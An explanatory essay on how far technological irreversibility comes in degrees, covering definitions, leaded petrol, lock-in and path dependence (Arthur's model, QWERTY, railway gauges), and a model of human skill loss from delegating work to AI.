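# Is Irreversibility in Technological Development a Matter of Degree and Institutional Choice?

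## What does it mean for a technology to be irreversible?

In ordinary speech, a technology is irreversible when the people who live with it can no longer get rid of it or undo its effects. Writers on technology and the environment apply the word to nuclear power, genetically modified crops, the burning of fossil fuels and, more recently, advanced artificial intelligence. They often speak of a point of no return, the stage after which a particular party can no longer bring about a particular outcome.

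People disagree about whether any technology is irreversible. A common view is that nobody can uninvent a technology, because the idea survives in books and in people's memories, and a ban only determines who uses it and how openly. Others answer that undoing a technology is a matter of cost and will. They argue that governments have prohibited substances, shut plants and torn out infrastructure, and that where governments left a technology alone, they mostly preferred not to pay for its removal. These views contradict each other only if they are about the same thing, which is far from clear. Finding out requires deciding what would count as undoing a technology.

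### From a puzzle to a scale

Read literally, "irreversible" applies either to everything or to nothing. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein points out in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008) that all losses are irreversible, because time runs one way. If Jones plays tennis this afternoon instead of working, those working hours are gone. If a government delays an oil project in Alaska for five years, the chance to use that oil during those years is gone too. The Alaskan example is awkward for anyone who treats irreversibility as a reason for caution, because here the cautious choice causes the irreversible loss.

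The other half comes from Pols and Romijn's *Irreversible Social Change* (2013), which draws on the political theorist Mathew Humphrey. With enough time, energy and resources, someone could in principle undo the effects of any change. Even the Greenland ice sheet could freeze again. A definition of irreversibility that allows either half is useless, so Pols and Romijn's first requirement is that it rule out both. They also want it to apply only where a change departs from a fairly stable state of affairs. If the last tigers are about to kill the last antelopes, and the only way to save the antelopes is to shoot the tigers, a species disappears either way, so irreversibility gives no reason to prefer one course.

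In *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, the energy economist Aviel Verbruggen (2013) defines reversibility as "the ability to maintain and to restore the functional performance of a system", a definition that Pols and Romijn adopt and amend. Under this definition, a change can be reversed without restoring the exact earlier state. A town that loses its bridge has reversed the loss once traffic crosses the river again, even if it crosses on a different bridge a little way upstream. Verbruggen leaves the choice of system, function and level of performance to the particular case, and that choice can be contentious. Someone who takes the national electricity supply as the system will call the closure of a coal mine reversible, since other plants can supply the power, but someone who takes the mining town as the system may not.

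Verbruggen then breaks reversibility into three variables. Duration is how long the impacts last. Revoking cost is the money, time and effort it takes to undo a decision and its effects. Substitutability is how far something else can replace the function or value of what is lost. It depends on how much weight people give to the lost thing's function relative to its strict identity.

Substitutability has to be settled first, because the cost of revoking an action cannot be measured until it is clear what would count as a replacement. That cost then measures how revocable the action is, and it changes with time. Suppose a city has torn out its tramway. If its residents will accept buses, the revoking cost is the price of a bus fleet, whether the city buys it this year or in twenty years. If they want trams, the cost is that of new track, which rises as buildings and parking spaces cover the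 old route. If they want the original tramway of 1910 and not a copy, no amount of money can bring it back. The demolition is the same in each case, but how revocable it is depends on what the residents would accept as a replacement.

With these variables, Verbruggen arranges changes along a scale that runs from flexibility through rigidity to preclusion, with irreversibility as the absolute end. A party can alter a flexible arrangement without much trouble and a rigid one only at serious expense, while preclusion means that the option is, for practical purposes, gone. Most of what people call irreversible falls somewhere in the middle. This nearly resolves the puzzle, because the passage of time no longer counts against reversibility by itself, and the cost of reversal at a given date replaces the assumption of unlimited resources. But Verbruggen holds that cost–benefit analysis works for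 simpler decisions and falters for the most complex, where trade-offs that nobody can express in money prevail. He singles out climate change as a case in which reversibility could turn into absolute irreversibility.

### Irreversible for whom?

Verbruggen's scale does not by itself settle who would pay to reverse a change. Pols and Romijn include that party in their definition. They propose that a change is irreversible for a party X if three conditions all hold. First, its effects will probably last at least as long as X does. Second, X lacks the capacities and resources to undo them and cannot acquire them. Third, the change has destroyed something that X has reason to regard as having no substitute, or created something that X has reason to regard as having no equivalent. The clause about creation covers things like nuclear waste, where the problem is what now exists.

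A change can be irreversible for one person or for the whole of humanity. Pols and Romijn call a change universally irreversible when even humanity acting together could not undo it, as when the last speaker of a language has died. They call it locally irreversible when only some people cannot undo it. A village cannot bring back a large forest or a drained lake, but a coordinated international effort might. A new law can be irreversible for a citizen who has to live under it but reversible for the government that passed it. Their case study is about land in Tanzania, where the government granted foreign investors 99-year leases. A lease of that length is a long contract for the country, but it lasts the rest of the lives of the smallholders who farmed the land.

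Strictly speaking, this definition gives a yes or no answer for each party and has no place for "somewhat irreversible". Degrees appear when we compare parties, since a province may be able to reverse a change that a household cannot, and a state may be able to reverse one that a province cannot. They also enter through the word "acquire". Whether villagers can get earth-moving machinery or a lawyer depends on who is willing to lend, pay or represent, and so on institutions, in the broad sense of lasting rules and organisations (regulators, treaties, markets, company policies) that shape what people can decide. A government could make a given loss more reversible for the villagers by funding the repair, without changing the technology that caused it. The definition therefore implies that the parties' capacities matter, but how much institutions can alter those capacities is an empirical question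 that it leaves open.

Because reversibility depends on capacity, Pols and Romijn point out, some harms make later ones harder to repair by damaging a community's ability to recover. This is true even if the later harm is no larger than one the community would once have recovered from easily. A party's position on the scale therefore depends on what has already happened to it, and an assessment that takes each technology separately will tend to overestimate reversibility.

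Their other objection to Verbruggen concerns restored function. People value some things for their function and others for their identity. If the Eiffel Tower fell and Paris built an exact copy, the city would have its landmark and ticket sales back, but many people would still say that the Eiffel Tower was gone. If the Javan rhinoceros died out and another large herbivore took over its grazing, the ecosystem might work as before. Under a definition based only on the system's performance, neither case would count as a lasting loss. This objection is stronger against Verbruggen's headline definition than against his whole account, because his substitutability variable already allows for strict identity. Pols and Romijn add that how much identity counts depends on X's own reasons, so an outsider who declares a new grove as good as the old sacred one is mistaken about reversibility.

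They also distinguish substitution from compensation, using Humphrey's example that a loaf of bread may compensate someone for the loss of a glass of water but will not quench thirst. Much of what is treated as undoing a technology's effects, such as payments to injured workers or to families who had to move, is compensation in this sense. These payments may be just and generous, but they do not make the change any more reversible.

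### Stopping a technology and undoing what it did

None of these definitions is specific to technologies. Verbruggen writes about the decisions of societies, and Pols and Romijn write about social change. The closest thing to a test for a technology comes from Jan Peter Bergen's doctoral thesis at Delft, *Reflections on the Reversibility of Nuclear Energy Technologies* (2017). It begins with the philosopher Ibo van de Poel's idea that introducing a new technology amounts to an experiment on society. Laboratory work cannot reveal every hazard, so people go on learning about the hazards after the technology is in use. If they may learn that they should not have introduced it, they ought to be able to act on that knowledge.

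From this Bergen derives two conditions. A technology is reversible if, first, society can stop its further development and deployment and, second, society can undo its undesirable outcomes so far. He includes institutional and symbolic outcomes as well as material ones. A reactor programme, for example, leaves behind spent fuel and may also leave behind a secretive agency and a national myth.

A technology can meet one condition without meeting the other. A state may be able to halt it overnight but have no way to clean up after it, or have the means to clean up but be unable to halt it. Specialists in radioactive waste use "reversibility" more narrowly. ICRPaedia's *Reversibility* (2019), a glossary entry from the International Commission on Radiological Protection, defines it as the ability in principle to reverse or reconsider decisions while a disposal system is under construction. A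 separate term, retrievability, covers getting the waste out again. Bergen finds these two concepts too narrow for judging a technology. An engineer can satisfy both for one repository without anyone having asked whether to build repositories at all. In *Reversible experiments*, he concludes that the deep burial of high-level waste fails both of his own conditions, and, more generally, that reversibility depends on the context and the technology and comes in degrees.

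Bergen's conditions, Verbruggen's costs and the party X together give a workable definition of reversibility as the ability of a given party to stop a technology and restore what it changed, within a stated time and at a stated cost. Calling a technology irreversible is not very informative without naming the party, the time and the cost.

They also need to name the object. At least four different things go by the name of "the technology", and each may or may not be open to reversal:

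- The knowledge of how the thing works, in publications, files and memories.
- The working capability to make it, which takes plants, tools, materials and people with practised hands.
- Its deployment, meaning the units in service and the habits and businesses around them.
- Its effects on bodies, landscapes, laws and whatever else it has touched.

People who say that a technology cannot be uninvented are talking about knowledge, and their claim is plausible, at least for knowledge that has spread widely. People who say that undoing a technology is a question of cost and will are nearly always talking about deployment. They can both be right, but they go wrong when they apply a conclusion about one aspect of a technology to another. A compound can go off the market even though chemists still know how to make it, and the damage it did can remain after sales stop. Bergen's first condition covers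 capability and deployment, and his second covers effects. Neither covers knowledge, unless one counts the knowledge itself as an undesirable outcome, as one might with the design of a weapon.

### Leaded petrol

Refiners began adding tetraethyl lead to petrol in the 1920s to prevent engine knock, badly timed ignition that wastes power and damages engines. For more than fifty years afterwards, car exhausts spread lead, which harms the developing brain, through air, dust and soil. Governments began phasing out the additive in the 1970s. In 2021 Algeria became the last country to stop selling leaded petrol for road vehicles.

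Judged by deployment, this is about as complete a reversal as one could hope for from a product that practically every motorist in the world once used. The knowledge remains, since the recipe is in any library. The capability has shrunk to very little but has not vanished, because many small piston-engined aircraft still burn leaded fuel. The question "for whom?" matters most for the effects. The table below considers a national government that decides to act and a child who grew up beside a busy road in 1970.

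| | The government | The child |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping further use | Can do it by law or by tax, over some years | Cannot do it |
| Undoing the outcomes | Can do it in part | Cannot do it |
| Duration | Years for lead in the air and in the average person's blood; generations for lead in roadside soil | A lifetime |
| Revoking cost | Changes at refineries, somewhat dearer fuel, care for older engines; far more if it also cleans the soil | No sum restores the lost ability |
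| Substitutability | High, as refiners have other ways to prevent knock | None; schooling and money may compensate |

Doctors can use drugs to remove some of the lead from a child's blood, but they have no treatment that restores the mental ability lost to lead exposure. For the child, this change meets every part of Pols and Romijn's definition of irreversibility, even though the government can accurately describe the episode as a policy it corrected.

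The table does not show the effect of timing. The government's revoking cost hardly depended on the year. A ministry that waited from 1975 to 1985 faced much the same refinery bill at the end as at the beginning, and perhaps a smaller one, since other countries had by then shown how to do it. For the ministry, the technology stayed reversible throughout. But in those ten years another generation of children passed the point at which a ban could help them. A measure of reversibility based only on the party with the power to decide leaves out this loss.

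Leaded petrol also helps to separate irreversibility from two ideas that people confuse with it. The first is inevitability. A development is inevitable if it would have happened whatever anyone chose, whereas irreversibility concerns what can be done after it has happened. Leaded petrol was not inevitable, because researchers at General Motors, where the additive originated, knew in the early 1920s that ethanol also suppressed knock, and the industry could have chosen differently. The child's injury was therefore avoidable, even though it was irreversible. In debates about technology, the confusion usually arises from arguments about rivalry. "If we do not build it, someone else will" is an argument for inevitability, and it would not show whether people could give the technology up later. Inevitability does affect irreversibility in one way. If others are likely to rediscover whatever a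 society abandons, the society has to keep giving it up, and the revoking cost should include that continuing effort.

An irreversible change need not be harmful. Pols and Romijn give education as an example of an irreversible change that is usually an improvement, and they speak of an irreversible harm only where a party has reason to regard at least one of the effects as harmful. Researchers on climate policy sometimes hope for irreversibility. *Irreversibilities in climate action* (Wilson, 2025), a set of slides for an anniversary of Britain's Tyndall Centre, includes as examples the points at which renewable power matches its rivals on cost and electric cars in Norway match others on purchase price. Someone who wants a country to stop using fossil fuels wants that change to last through new governments and swings in the oil price, but objects when a coal-fired grid is just as hard to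 reverse.

### How researchers use the word

Scientists who rely on the term "irreversibility" mostly do not define it. Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024), in *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, searched scientific databases, read 996 articles in full and kept 91, published between 1997 and 2023, in which irreversibility or reversibility was important to the argument or the results. Of these 91 articles, 74.7 percent did not define or explain the term, but more than half used it as a main criterion of analysis. The team also looked briefly at 319 other articles that used the words in passing. About two thirds of those did not specify what they meant, and 38.1 percent contained a warning.

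Where definitions of irreversibility exist, they differ enough that the same change can be irreversible under one and reversible under another. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in the glossary of its fifth assessment report, called a disturbed state irreversible on a given timescale if natural recovery takes substantially longer than the disturbance took to arrive. The sixth report instead compares recovery time with the "time scale of interest". A lake that turns murky in ten years and needs a hundred to clear would probably count as irreversibly changed under the older definition. Under the newer one, the answer depends on whether the reader cares about the next fifty years or the next thousand. Buhr and colleagues note that two of the most influential papers on climate tipping points distinguish a political horizon of less than a century from an ethical one of 1,000 or 10,000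 years. Both of the panel's definitions count only recovery by natural processes, which suits an ice sheet but would be a strange test for a technology, where the question is what people can do about it.

Hysteresis, the failure of a system to return to its former state when the cause of a change is removed, creates similar confusion. Some ecologists treat it as limited reversibility, because a larger push in the opposite direction would still restore the old state. Others call the same behaviour irreversible. In one paper in the sample, glacier researchers resorted to "permanently irreversible" for cases where the old state cannot be restored.

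Buhr and colleagues sort uses of the term "irreversibility" into descriptive, normative and rhetorical ones. In thermodynamics, where the scientific concept took shape in the nineteenth century, the term is neutral and describes an ordinary property of nearly every real process. In research on environmental damage, it has become what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. Calling the loss of a reef irreversible means saying that the reef will not grow back and implying that somebody should have prevented the loss. Elsewhere, the word is used mainly to raise alarm, though not always to urge restraint. The review cites an analysis of arguments for climate engineering in which the prospect of irreversible change served as a reason to deploy a drastic new technology.

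The review covers the natural sciences of the environment and excludes work on combined social and ecological systems, so its percentages don't measure how engineers or technology policy specialists use the word "irreversible". There is little reason to expect them to use it more carefully. One finding does apply directly to technology. In practice, "irreversible" sometimes means that those in charge judge a change too costly to reverse, so a budget decision is presented as a fact about nature. When a writer uses the word in an argument about a technology, readers can fairly ask whether the writer has estimated the cost of reversal, has merely assumed that nobody would pay it, or believes that reversal is impossible at any price.

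### Where the scale stops

That last possibility is the serious difficulty for anyone who thinks irreversibility is always a matter of degree. Suppose the last members of a species have died and no living cells are in storage. If no course of action would bring the species back, its extinction does not belong on Verbruggen's scale, even at the far right, where revoking costs are enormous, because a cost is the cost of doing something. It would then be wrong to call the extinction "extremely expensive" to reverse, even if that sounds cautious. The difference matters in practice because people can spread a high cost over many payers, insure against it, or leave it to richer descendants, but can do none of this with an extinct species.

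Sunstein draws a similar distinction from law and economics. He thinks that environmentalists who invoke irreversibility have two separate ideas in mind. The first is option value, the idea that when information is missing, it is worth paying something to keep a choice open until more is known. This idea allows for degrees, since one can pay more or less for an option. The second is that some losses are qualitatively distinctive and cannot be captured by a common measure. His leading example is the extinction of species. He adds that such goods are not infinitely valuable. This answers the objection that protecting a species of beetle would rule out ever building a road, because one can regard a loss as different in kind and still accept it for a good enough reason.

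## How does a technology become hard to abandon?

Extinction is an extreme case of irreversibility. Most technologies become hard to abandon gradually, as people spend money on them, learn to use them and arrange other things around them. Each step adds a little to the cost of abandoning the technology. Economists call the result lock-in, where a technology persists because leaving it costs more than staying. Lock-in often goes together with path dependence, where the outcome depends on earlier events, some of them accidental.

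### Money, practice and other people's choices

Money already spent is the simplest obstacle. Suppose a factory's old boiler produces heat at a running cost of 60 per unit. Counting both purchase and running costs, a heat pump would produce it for 75 and a new boiler for 90. An owner without a boiler would buy the heat pump, but an owner with a working one would keep it, because she can't recover the money spent on it. Even the best-known critics of lock-in theory, Liebowitz and Margolis, accept in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* (1995) that a firm will sensibly keep an inferior technology while its running costs are below the full cost of the replacement.

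This obstacle lasts only until the boilers wear out. Their owners will then choose heat pumps by themselves, so a government that can wait doesn't need to do anything. If it wants the boilers gone this winter, it has to compensate the owners for the years of service they lose.

Practice gives a technology an advantage that, unlike a sunk cost, does not disappear when the equipment wears out. Engineers improve a technology as they see how it behaves in use, so the technology with more users tends to get better faster. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) gives the example of supersonic aircraft, which designers improved quickly once real models had spent time in the air. Cowan (1990) explains the history of nuclear power in the same way. The US Navy adopted the light-water reactor early, for submarines, and put a great deal of work into it. Light water was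 therefore well ahead when a market for civilian reactors appeared, and it was entrenched by the time rival designs were ready, despite a reputation for being inferior to them. Even a utility that had never owned a reactor had good reason to order the design with the longest record.

Some technologies also become more useful to each person as other people adopt them, which economists call a network effect. *Path Dependence*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of economic history, uses the example of railways. A track gauge, the distance between the rails, is worth more to a railway when more of the lines it connects with have the same gauge. A company that changes its gauge alone cuts itself off from its neighbours, but if they all change together, each pays for the work on its own track and nobody loses the connection. Most railways in the American South used a gauge of five feet until 1886,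 when the companies agreed on a date and moved one rail inwards by three inches, along more than 11,000 miles of track, in about two days. Acting together, the companies turned a change that had been nearly impossible for any one of them into a large but ordinary engineering job.

### Rules and organisations that grow around a technology

The southern railways had an organisation that could set a date for the change, but the organisations around a technology often help keep it in place. In *Understanding Carbon Lock-in* (2000), Gregory Unruh argued that fossil fuels persist because technologies and institutions developed together into what he called a techno-institutional complex. His clearest case is electricity in twentieth-century America, where regulators allowed utilities to earn a return on what they invested, so the utilities built more plant. Larger plants made power cheaper, people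 used more of it, and regulators approved still more plant to meet the growing demand. This could continue even if nobody preferred coal. A competitor with a cheaper generator would also have needed new rules on prices, grid connections and safety, and engineers trained to work with it.

The political scientist Paul Pierson, in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000), thinks politics is more prone to lock-in than markets are. A firm that backs a bad product loses money and may close, but no process removes bad laws as regularly. Elected politicians often leave office before the benefits of a reform arrive. Legislators also make some rules hard to change so as to bind their successors, and groups that gain from a rule can use those gains to defend it.

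Institutions can therefore make a technology harder or easier to abandon. When a government writes a technology into its building codes, school courses and tax system, it makes the technology harder to abandon, and it can sometimes undo part of that by changing them. It may be reluctant to do so if businesses that depend on the technology fund campaigns or employ many voters.

### Arthur's model of competing technologies

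Arthur turned several of these processes into a small mathematical model, best known from *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989). Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one, and nobody owns either of them. Buyers arrive one at a time, in random order, as their old equipment wears out, and each chooses A or B and keeps it. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B. A buyer's benefit from a technology is how much it suits her plus a bonus for every earlier buyer who chose it.

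Suppose that B suits some buyers better by 10 points, and that each earlier adopter adds 2 points to a technology's value. Write nA and nB for the numbers who have already adopted A and B. A buyer who prefers B will nevertheless choose A when

2 × nA > 10 + 2 × nB

that is, when A's lead, nA − nB, is greater than 10 ÷ 2 = 5. Let the buyers who prefer A be a mirror image, so that they give up on A when B leads by more than 5.

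Until one technology leads by 6, all buyers follow their own taste. (This assumes that a buyer who is exactly torn does so too.) Each buyer moves the lead up or down by one, like a running count of heads minus tails. The lead eventually reaches 6 in one direction or the other, which takes 36 buyers on average from an equal start. If A is ahead, the next buyer who prefers B chooses A. That widens the lead and gives later buyers who prefer B even more reason to choose A, so nobody chooses B again.

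| A's lead | What a buyer who prefers B gains by choosing A | Chance that A takes the whole market |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 50% |
| 3 | −4 | 75% |
| 5 | 0 | 92% |
| 6 | +2 | Certain |
| 20 | +30 | Certain |
| 100 | +190 | Certain |

Each purchase changes the payoffs by the same 2 points, but the market's behaviour changes completely when A's lead grows from 5 to 6. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online appendix on the model, calls this barrier "a point of no return". Buyers who each decide alone cannot reverse the lead after that point, but a government could pay them to choose B. At a lead of 6, a subsidy of slightly more than 2 points each would bring the buyers who prefer B back to it and stop the lead from growing steadily. To shrink the lead reliably, the government would also have to win over the buyers who prefer A, which takes more than 22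 points each. Every further sale of A raises both figures by 2 points, so at a lead of 100 they are 190 and 210.

Arthur likewise argued that once a market has locked in, a small subsidy to the losing technology achieves nothing, while a large one may tip the whole market and drive out the winner. Governments that want to keep both technologies in use, as with road and rail freight, therefore have a very narrow range of subsidies that would work.

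The model assumes that the bonus for past adoption keeps growing. If it stopped at 8 points, it could never outweigh a 10-point preference, and A and B would share the market indefinitely. Arthur makes the same point about technologies whose improvement levels off, and he notes that others, such as hydroelectric power, become more expensive with use because good dam sites run out. Two rival cotton-spinning machines shared the market until the 1920s because one worked well only with a narrow range of cotton and the other could handle more.

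In this example, buyers as a group also do equally well whether A or B wins, since the same number end up disappointed either way. Lock-in by itself doesn't imply that anybody made a mistake. But Arthur believed mistakes were possible, and the best-known argument about lock-in is about whether they really happen.

### The keyboard dispute

The QWERTY arrangement of letters on English keyboards made this subject famous. *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (David, 1985) traces the layout to the 1870s, when an inventor rearranged the keys of an early typewriter to stop its type bars from jamming. The manufacturer, Remington, was close to bankruptcy by 1878. At the start of the 1880s, there were probably not many more than 5,000 QWERTY machines in the United States, and other manufacturers had built typewriters that didn't need the layout to prevent jams. The ten letters in one rival keyboard's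 main row were enough to write over 70 percent of English words.

In the late 1880s, teachers began teaching touch typing on Remington's layout. Typists wanted to learn the layout that employers had, and employers wanted machines that typists could already use. Manufacturers could rearrange the keys cheaply, but trained typists could not easily change their habits, so manufacturers adopted the layout typists knew. By the mid-1890s the industry was settling on QWERTY. August Dvorak and a colleague patented a layout in 1932 that was supposed to be much faster, and David reports that US Navy experiments in the 1940s found that retraining typists on it paid for itself within ten days. He concluded that competition had standardised the industry too early "on the wrong system".

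In *The Fable of the Keys*, Liebowitz and Margolis (1990) reviewed the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak's layout. The Navy had compared 14 typists retrained on Dvorak with 18 given extra practice on QWERTY, but its report does not make clear whether the comparison was fair. An article on the website of the Independent Institute, an American think tank, calls the early evidence for Dvorak "extremely thin". In *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, Kay (2013) goes further and argues that QWERTY and its French and German relatives were efficient solutions to their users' problems. David's history of how QWERTY spread may well be right, but the evidence that it was the wrong layout is weak.

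In their 1995 paper Liebowitz and Margolis made a more general objection. Some early choices last for decades without doing harm, and others turn out badly in ways nobody could have foreseen. They argue that a lock-in counts against the market only if people passed over an alternative that was better, could have been recognised as better at the time, and was worth the cost of reaching. They also doubt that this happens often, because someone could usually make money by preventing it. In one of Arthur's examples, A is worth 10 to its first adopter and B only 4, but B improves faster and would overtake A after 30 adoptions. Buyers who look only at today's payoff all choose A. But if each technology had an owner who expected 100 adopters, Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that A's owner could profitably spend up to 1,450 on attracting early buyers and B's owner up to 2,090, so B's owner could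 outbid A's.

Betamax video recorders lost their early lead to VHS, although the usual account of lock-in implies that such a lead should be decisive. Sony began selling its Betamax machine in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format used a larger cassette, and in 1977 the electronics company RCA offered a VHS machine that could record for four hours, compared with two for Betamax. Within months VHS was outselling Betamax.

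The argument from ownership, though, works only when somebody owns the better technology and can collect the reward for promoting it. Arthur's model is explicitly about technologies that nobody owns, and nobody owns a side of the road or the practice of burning coal. People who are not yet born also cannot pay an owner to choose the path that would suit them.

Much of the dispute doesn't matter for reversibility, because a technology can be as good as any rival and still be very hard to abandon. Liebowitz and Margolis agree that such durable choices are everywhere and object only to calling them failures. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone, 2019) therefore uses "lock-in" to mean strong path dependence, without judging the quality of the path. The keyboard remains a good example of lock-in in this sense. Any computer can now switch to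 the Dvorak layout in its settings, without new hardware, but few people switch because their typing habits are hard to replace.

Liebowitz and Margolis's test also counts the cost of getting everyone to switch together. If that cost is too high, they say, no better alternative was really available. That is a reasonable way to judge markets, but the cost is not a fixed property of the technology. Arthur's paper opens with drivers on an island who settle by chance on one side of the road and cannot afterwards change by individual choice. Sweden was in that position until 1967. Its parliament decided on the change in 1963, the authorities spent four years preparing signs, buses and drivers, and early on 3 September 1967 all traffic moved from the left to the right. No driver could safely have switched alone, but parliament could require everyone to switch at once, which lowered the cost of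 coordination enough to make the change feasible.

In *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, David replied that his critics had misread what path dependence implies for policy. He also accused his profession of "sunk cost hysteresis" in its own thinking. The phrase describes a common result of the processes above, in which a change outlasts its cause because of money already spent. Suppose gas becomes so expensive that the factory owner scraps her boiler and buys the heat pump. When gas becomes cheap again, she keeps the pump because she has already paid for it.

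### When the old skill disappears

The factory owner could buy another boiler, but hysteresis is more serious when people have lost the older way of doing things. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone point out that trying to eliminate electricity today would very likely cause a catastrophic loss of life, because hospitals and trade now depend on it. Hospitals ran without electricity in 1850, but hardly anyone now knows how to run one that way.

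Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, built a model of this process for artificial intelligence. It has two variables, both between 0 and 1. H is people's skill at some kind of work, and D is the share of that work that they delegate to AI. Skill changes according to

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The left side is the rate at which skill rises or falls. The first term on the right is learning, at a speed set by α. It contains (1 − D) because people learn only from the work they still do themselves, and H because what they already know helps them learn more. The small number ε stands for what they can relearn through education or training when their own skill is almost gone. The last term is forgetting, at a speed set by β, and it grows with delegation.

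A second equation describes delegation:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)(1 − D)D + δD(1 − D)D̄

K is the AI's capability. People delegate more when the AI is better than they are (K greater than H), at a rate set by γ. They also copy one another, and δ measures how much the average share that others delegate, D̄, influences them. The factors D and (1 − D) keep the share between 0 and 1.

The two equations form a feedback loop. When people delegate more, they practice less and lose skill, so the AI performs even better relative to them and they delegate still more. As long as K is below 1, there are two stable outcomes. People either keep their full skill and delegate nothing, or delegate everything and have no skill left. A threshold separates these outcomes, and a population that drifts across it continues toward the other outcome.

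To see where that happens, Park and colleagues simulated 100 people over 200 time steps at many levels of K. With K below 0.80, average skill stayed above 0.80. It was 0.594 at a K of 0.85, 0.162 at 0.90, and 0.045 at 0.95. Most of the skill was lost when the AI improved by a few points, although earlier improvements at least as large had done little harm. They put the critical level at about 0.85, and between 0.82 and 0.92 under other settings. They call it a hypothesis that follows from the model, not an established fact.

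The point of no return depends partly on how skilled people are when the AI arrives and how much work they have already handed over. The simulated people began with a skill of 0.8 and delegated a tenth of their work. When Park and colleagues instead started their equations from a skill of 0.95 and 2 percent delegation, without random disturbances, skill stayed close to 1 for every K below 1.

### Is the loss permanent?

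Park and colleagues describe the state without skill as practically irreversible. They write that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover, and their supplement estimates about 2,000 time steps to get from no skill to half. Their equation does not support this. With the AI removed (D = 0) and their standard values of α = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, the equation gives about 92 steps. The larger estimate does not account for relearning speeding up as skill returns. Elsewhere they give a recovery time of 77.8 steps, which matches the equation if people start with a skill of 0.01.

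In the model, skill takes only slightly longer to recover than to lose. If people delegate everything to the AI and forget at the standard rate of β = 0.03, their skill falls from 0.95 to 0.05 in about 98 steps. Once the AI is gone, their skill recovers to 0.95 in about 113 steps.

People stay in the trap mostly because of the second equation. As long as the AI is available and better than they are, anyone who starts to relearn has a reason to delegate again. A person acting alone therefore stays dependent, while an authority that can keep delegation at zero gets the skill back in roughly the time it took to lose it. The authority's revoking cost is everything the AI would have produced in the meantime, which could be very large. The loss is strictly irreversible in the model only when skill and ε are both exactly zero. Nobody can then do the work and there is no outside source to learn it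 from, so the learning term stays at zero forever.

Schools and archives matter because they can speed recovery. When Park and colleagues raised the outside supply, ε, from 0.01 to 0.25, the recovery time fell from 77.8 steps to 28.0. But their equation multiplies ε by (1 − D), so the outside supply helps only those who practise, and a library of manuals would not help a population that delegates all its work.

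Schools could instead make pupils do the work by hand, whatever happens in offices. Suppose such teaching restores missing skill at a rate σ, which adds a term σ(1 − H) to the first equation. Even when everyone delegates everything at work, skill no longer falls to zero. It settles where teaching and forgetting balance, at σ ÷ (σ + β), so more teaching leaves a society with more skill. With σ = 0.01 and β = 0.03, that level is a quarter of full skill. People would still depend on the AI from day to day, but if it disappeared and the teaching went on, they could get back to half skill in about 14 steps, compared with 92 for a population that starts with no skill and has no such teaching.

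The team also tested compulsory practice. With K at 0.9, average skill was 0.159 without a policy, 0.305 when people had to do 20 percent of tasks without AI, and 0.528 at 40 percent. The abstract correctly describes the first improvement as preserving 92 percent more capability, but people still had less than a third of full skill. Breakdowns also preserved skill, because each one forced people to practise. Skill was 0.127 with a perfectly reliable AI and 0.346 with one that was unavailable a quarter of the time.

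One objection is that people who stop doing one kind of work can become better at another, as happened with calculators. Park and colleagues tested this with two skills that compete for the same hours. When the AI could do only one and people spent all the time it freed on the other, their overall capability rose modestly. Once the AI could do both, both skills collapsed. The objection holds for narrow tools, but for AI it depends on whether people still do some valuable work better than the AI does.

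### What has anyone measured?

The most direct evidence comes from a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* by Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues. It covered 19 experienced endoscopists at four centres in Poland, who use a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. The centres had introduced AI software that marks suspicious spots on the screen. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 percent of 795 examinations before the introduction and in 22.4 percent of 648 afterwards. The drop of 6.0 percentage points, with an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5, is about a fifth of the original rate.

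The study was observational and compared different patients in the two periods, so a change in workload or in who came for examination could have caused part of the drop. If the software did cause it, the doctors may have become less watchful because they were used to having help, rather than forgotten their skills. They went on doing many examinations without AI during those months, which in Park and colleagues' model should have protected them from forgetting. Watchfulness could return much faster than a lost skill.

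Park and colleagues use this result to set β, the rate of forgetting, at 0.02 per week. A single drop fits any declining curve, so it is little help in predicting later losses. Doctors who delegated everything and forgot at that rate for a year would lose about two thirds of their ability. But if the measured drop came from doctors relaxing rather than forgetting, the loss might have gone no further.

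The other measurements have similar limits. In a 2025 experiment by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, students who had unrestricted use of GPT-4 in four 90-minute practice sessions scored 17 percent lower in a later exam without it than students who had practised without AI. A version that gave hints and withheld answers removed the disadvantage. These students were learning new material, so the 17 percent gap probably reflects skill they never acquired. Park and colleagues count it as forgetting. They also cite the group that received hints as early support for their account of recovery, but that group had no loss to recover from. The experiment does show that a tool's design can affect whether its users end up with less skill.

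Park and colleagues cite a study in which 38 percent of airline pilots failed basic tests of awareness in a simulator after years of flying with automation, though the pilots' manual control held up well. They treat this as a 38 percent loss of average skill, which is a rough conversion. But the pattern fits their first equation, since pilots still practise some manual flying but had handed over nearly all of the monitoring. In line with the model, American regulators have responded with safety notices that encourage airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload is low.

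Park and colleagues' broadest test uses school mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, with internet use as a proxy for delegation to AI. Their model fits the 102 scores closely with only three adjustable numbers, but they accept that this cannot show what caused the changes. None of the countries went through a collapse, so the scores cannot confirm a critical threshold either. They say the evidence so far supports the rates of decline, but not the threshold or the failure to recover.

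To test whether the skill recovers, researchers would have to take the tool away and keep measuring. The Polish study compared two three-month periods and did not follow the doctors through a long stretch without the software. The effect would be easy to reverse if their detection rate climbed back to 28 percent within weeks. A rate still at 22 percent after a year of unaided practice would be the first good evidence of hysteresis in a skill that people had shared with AI.

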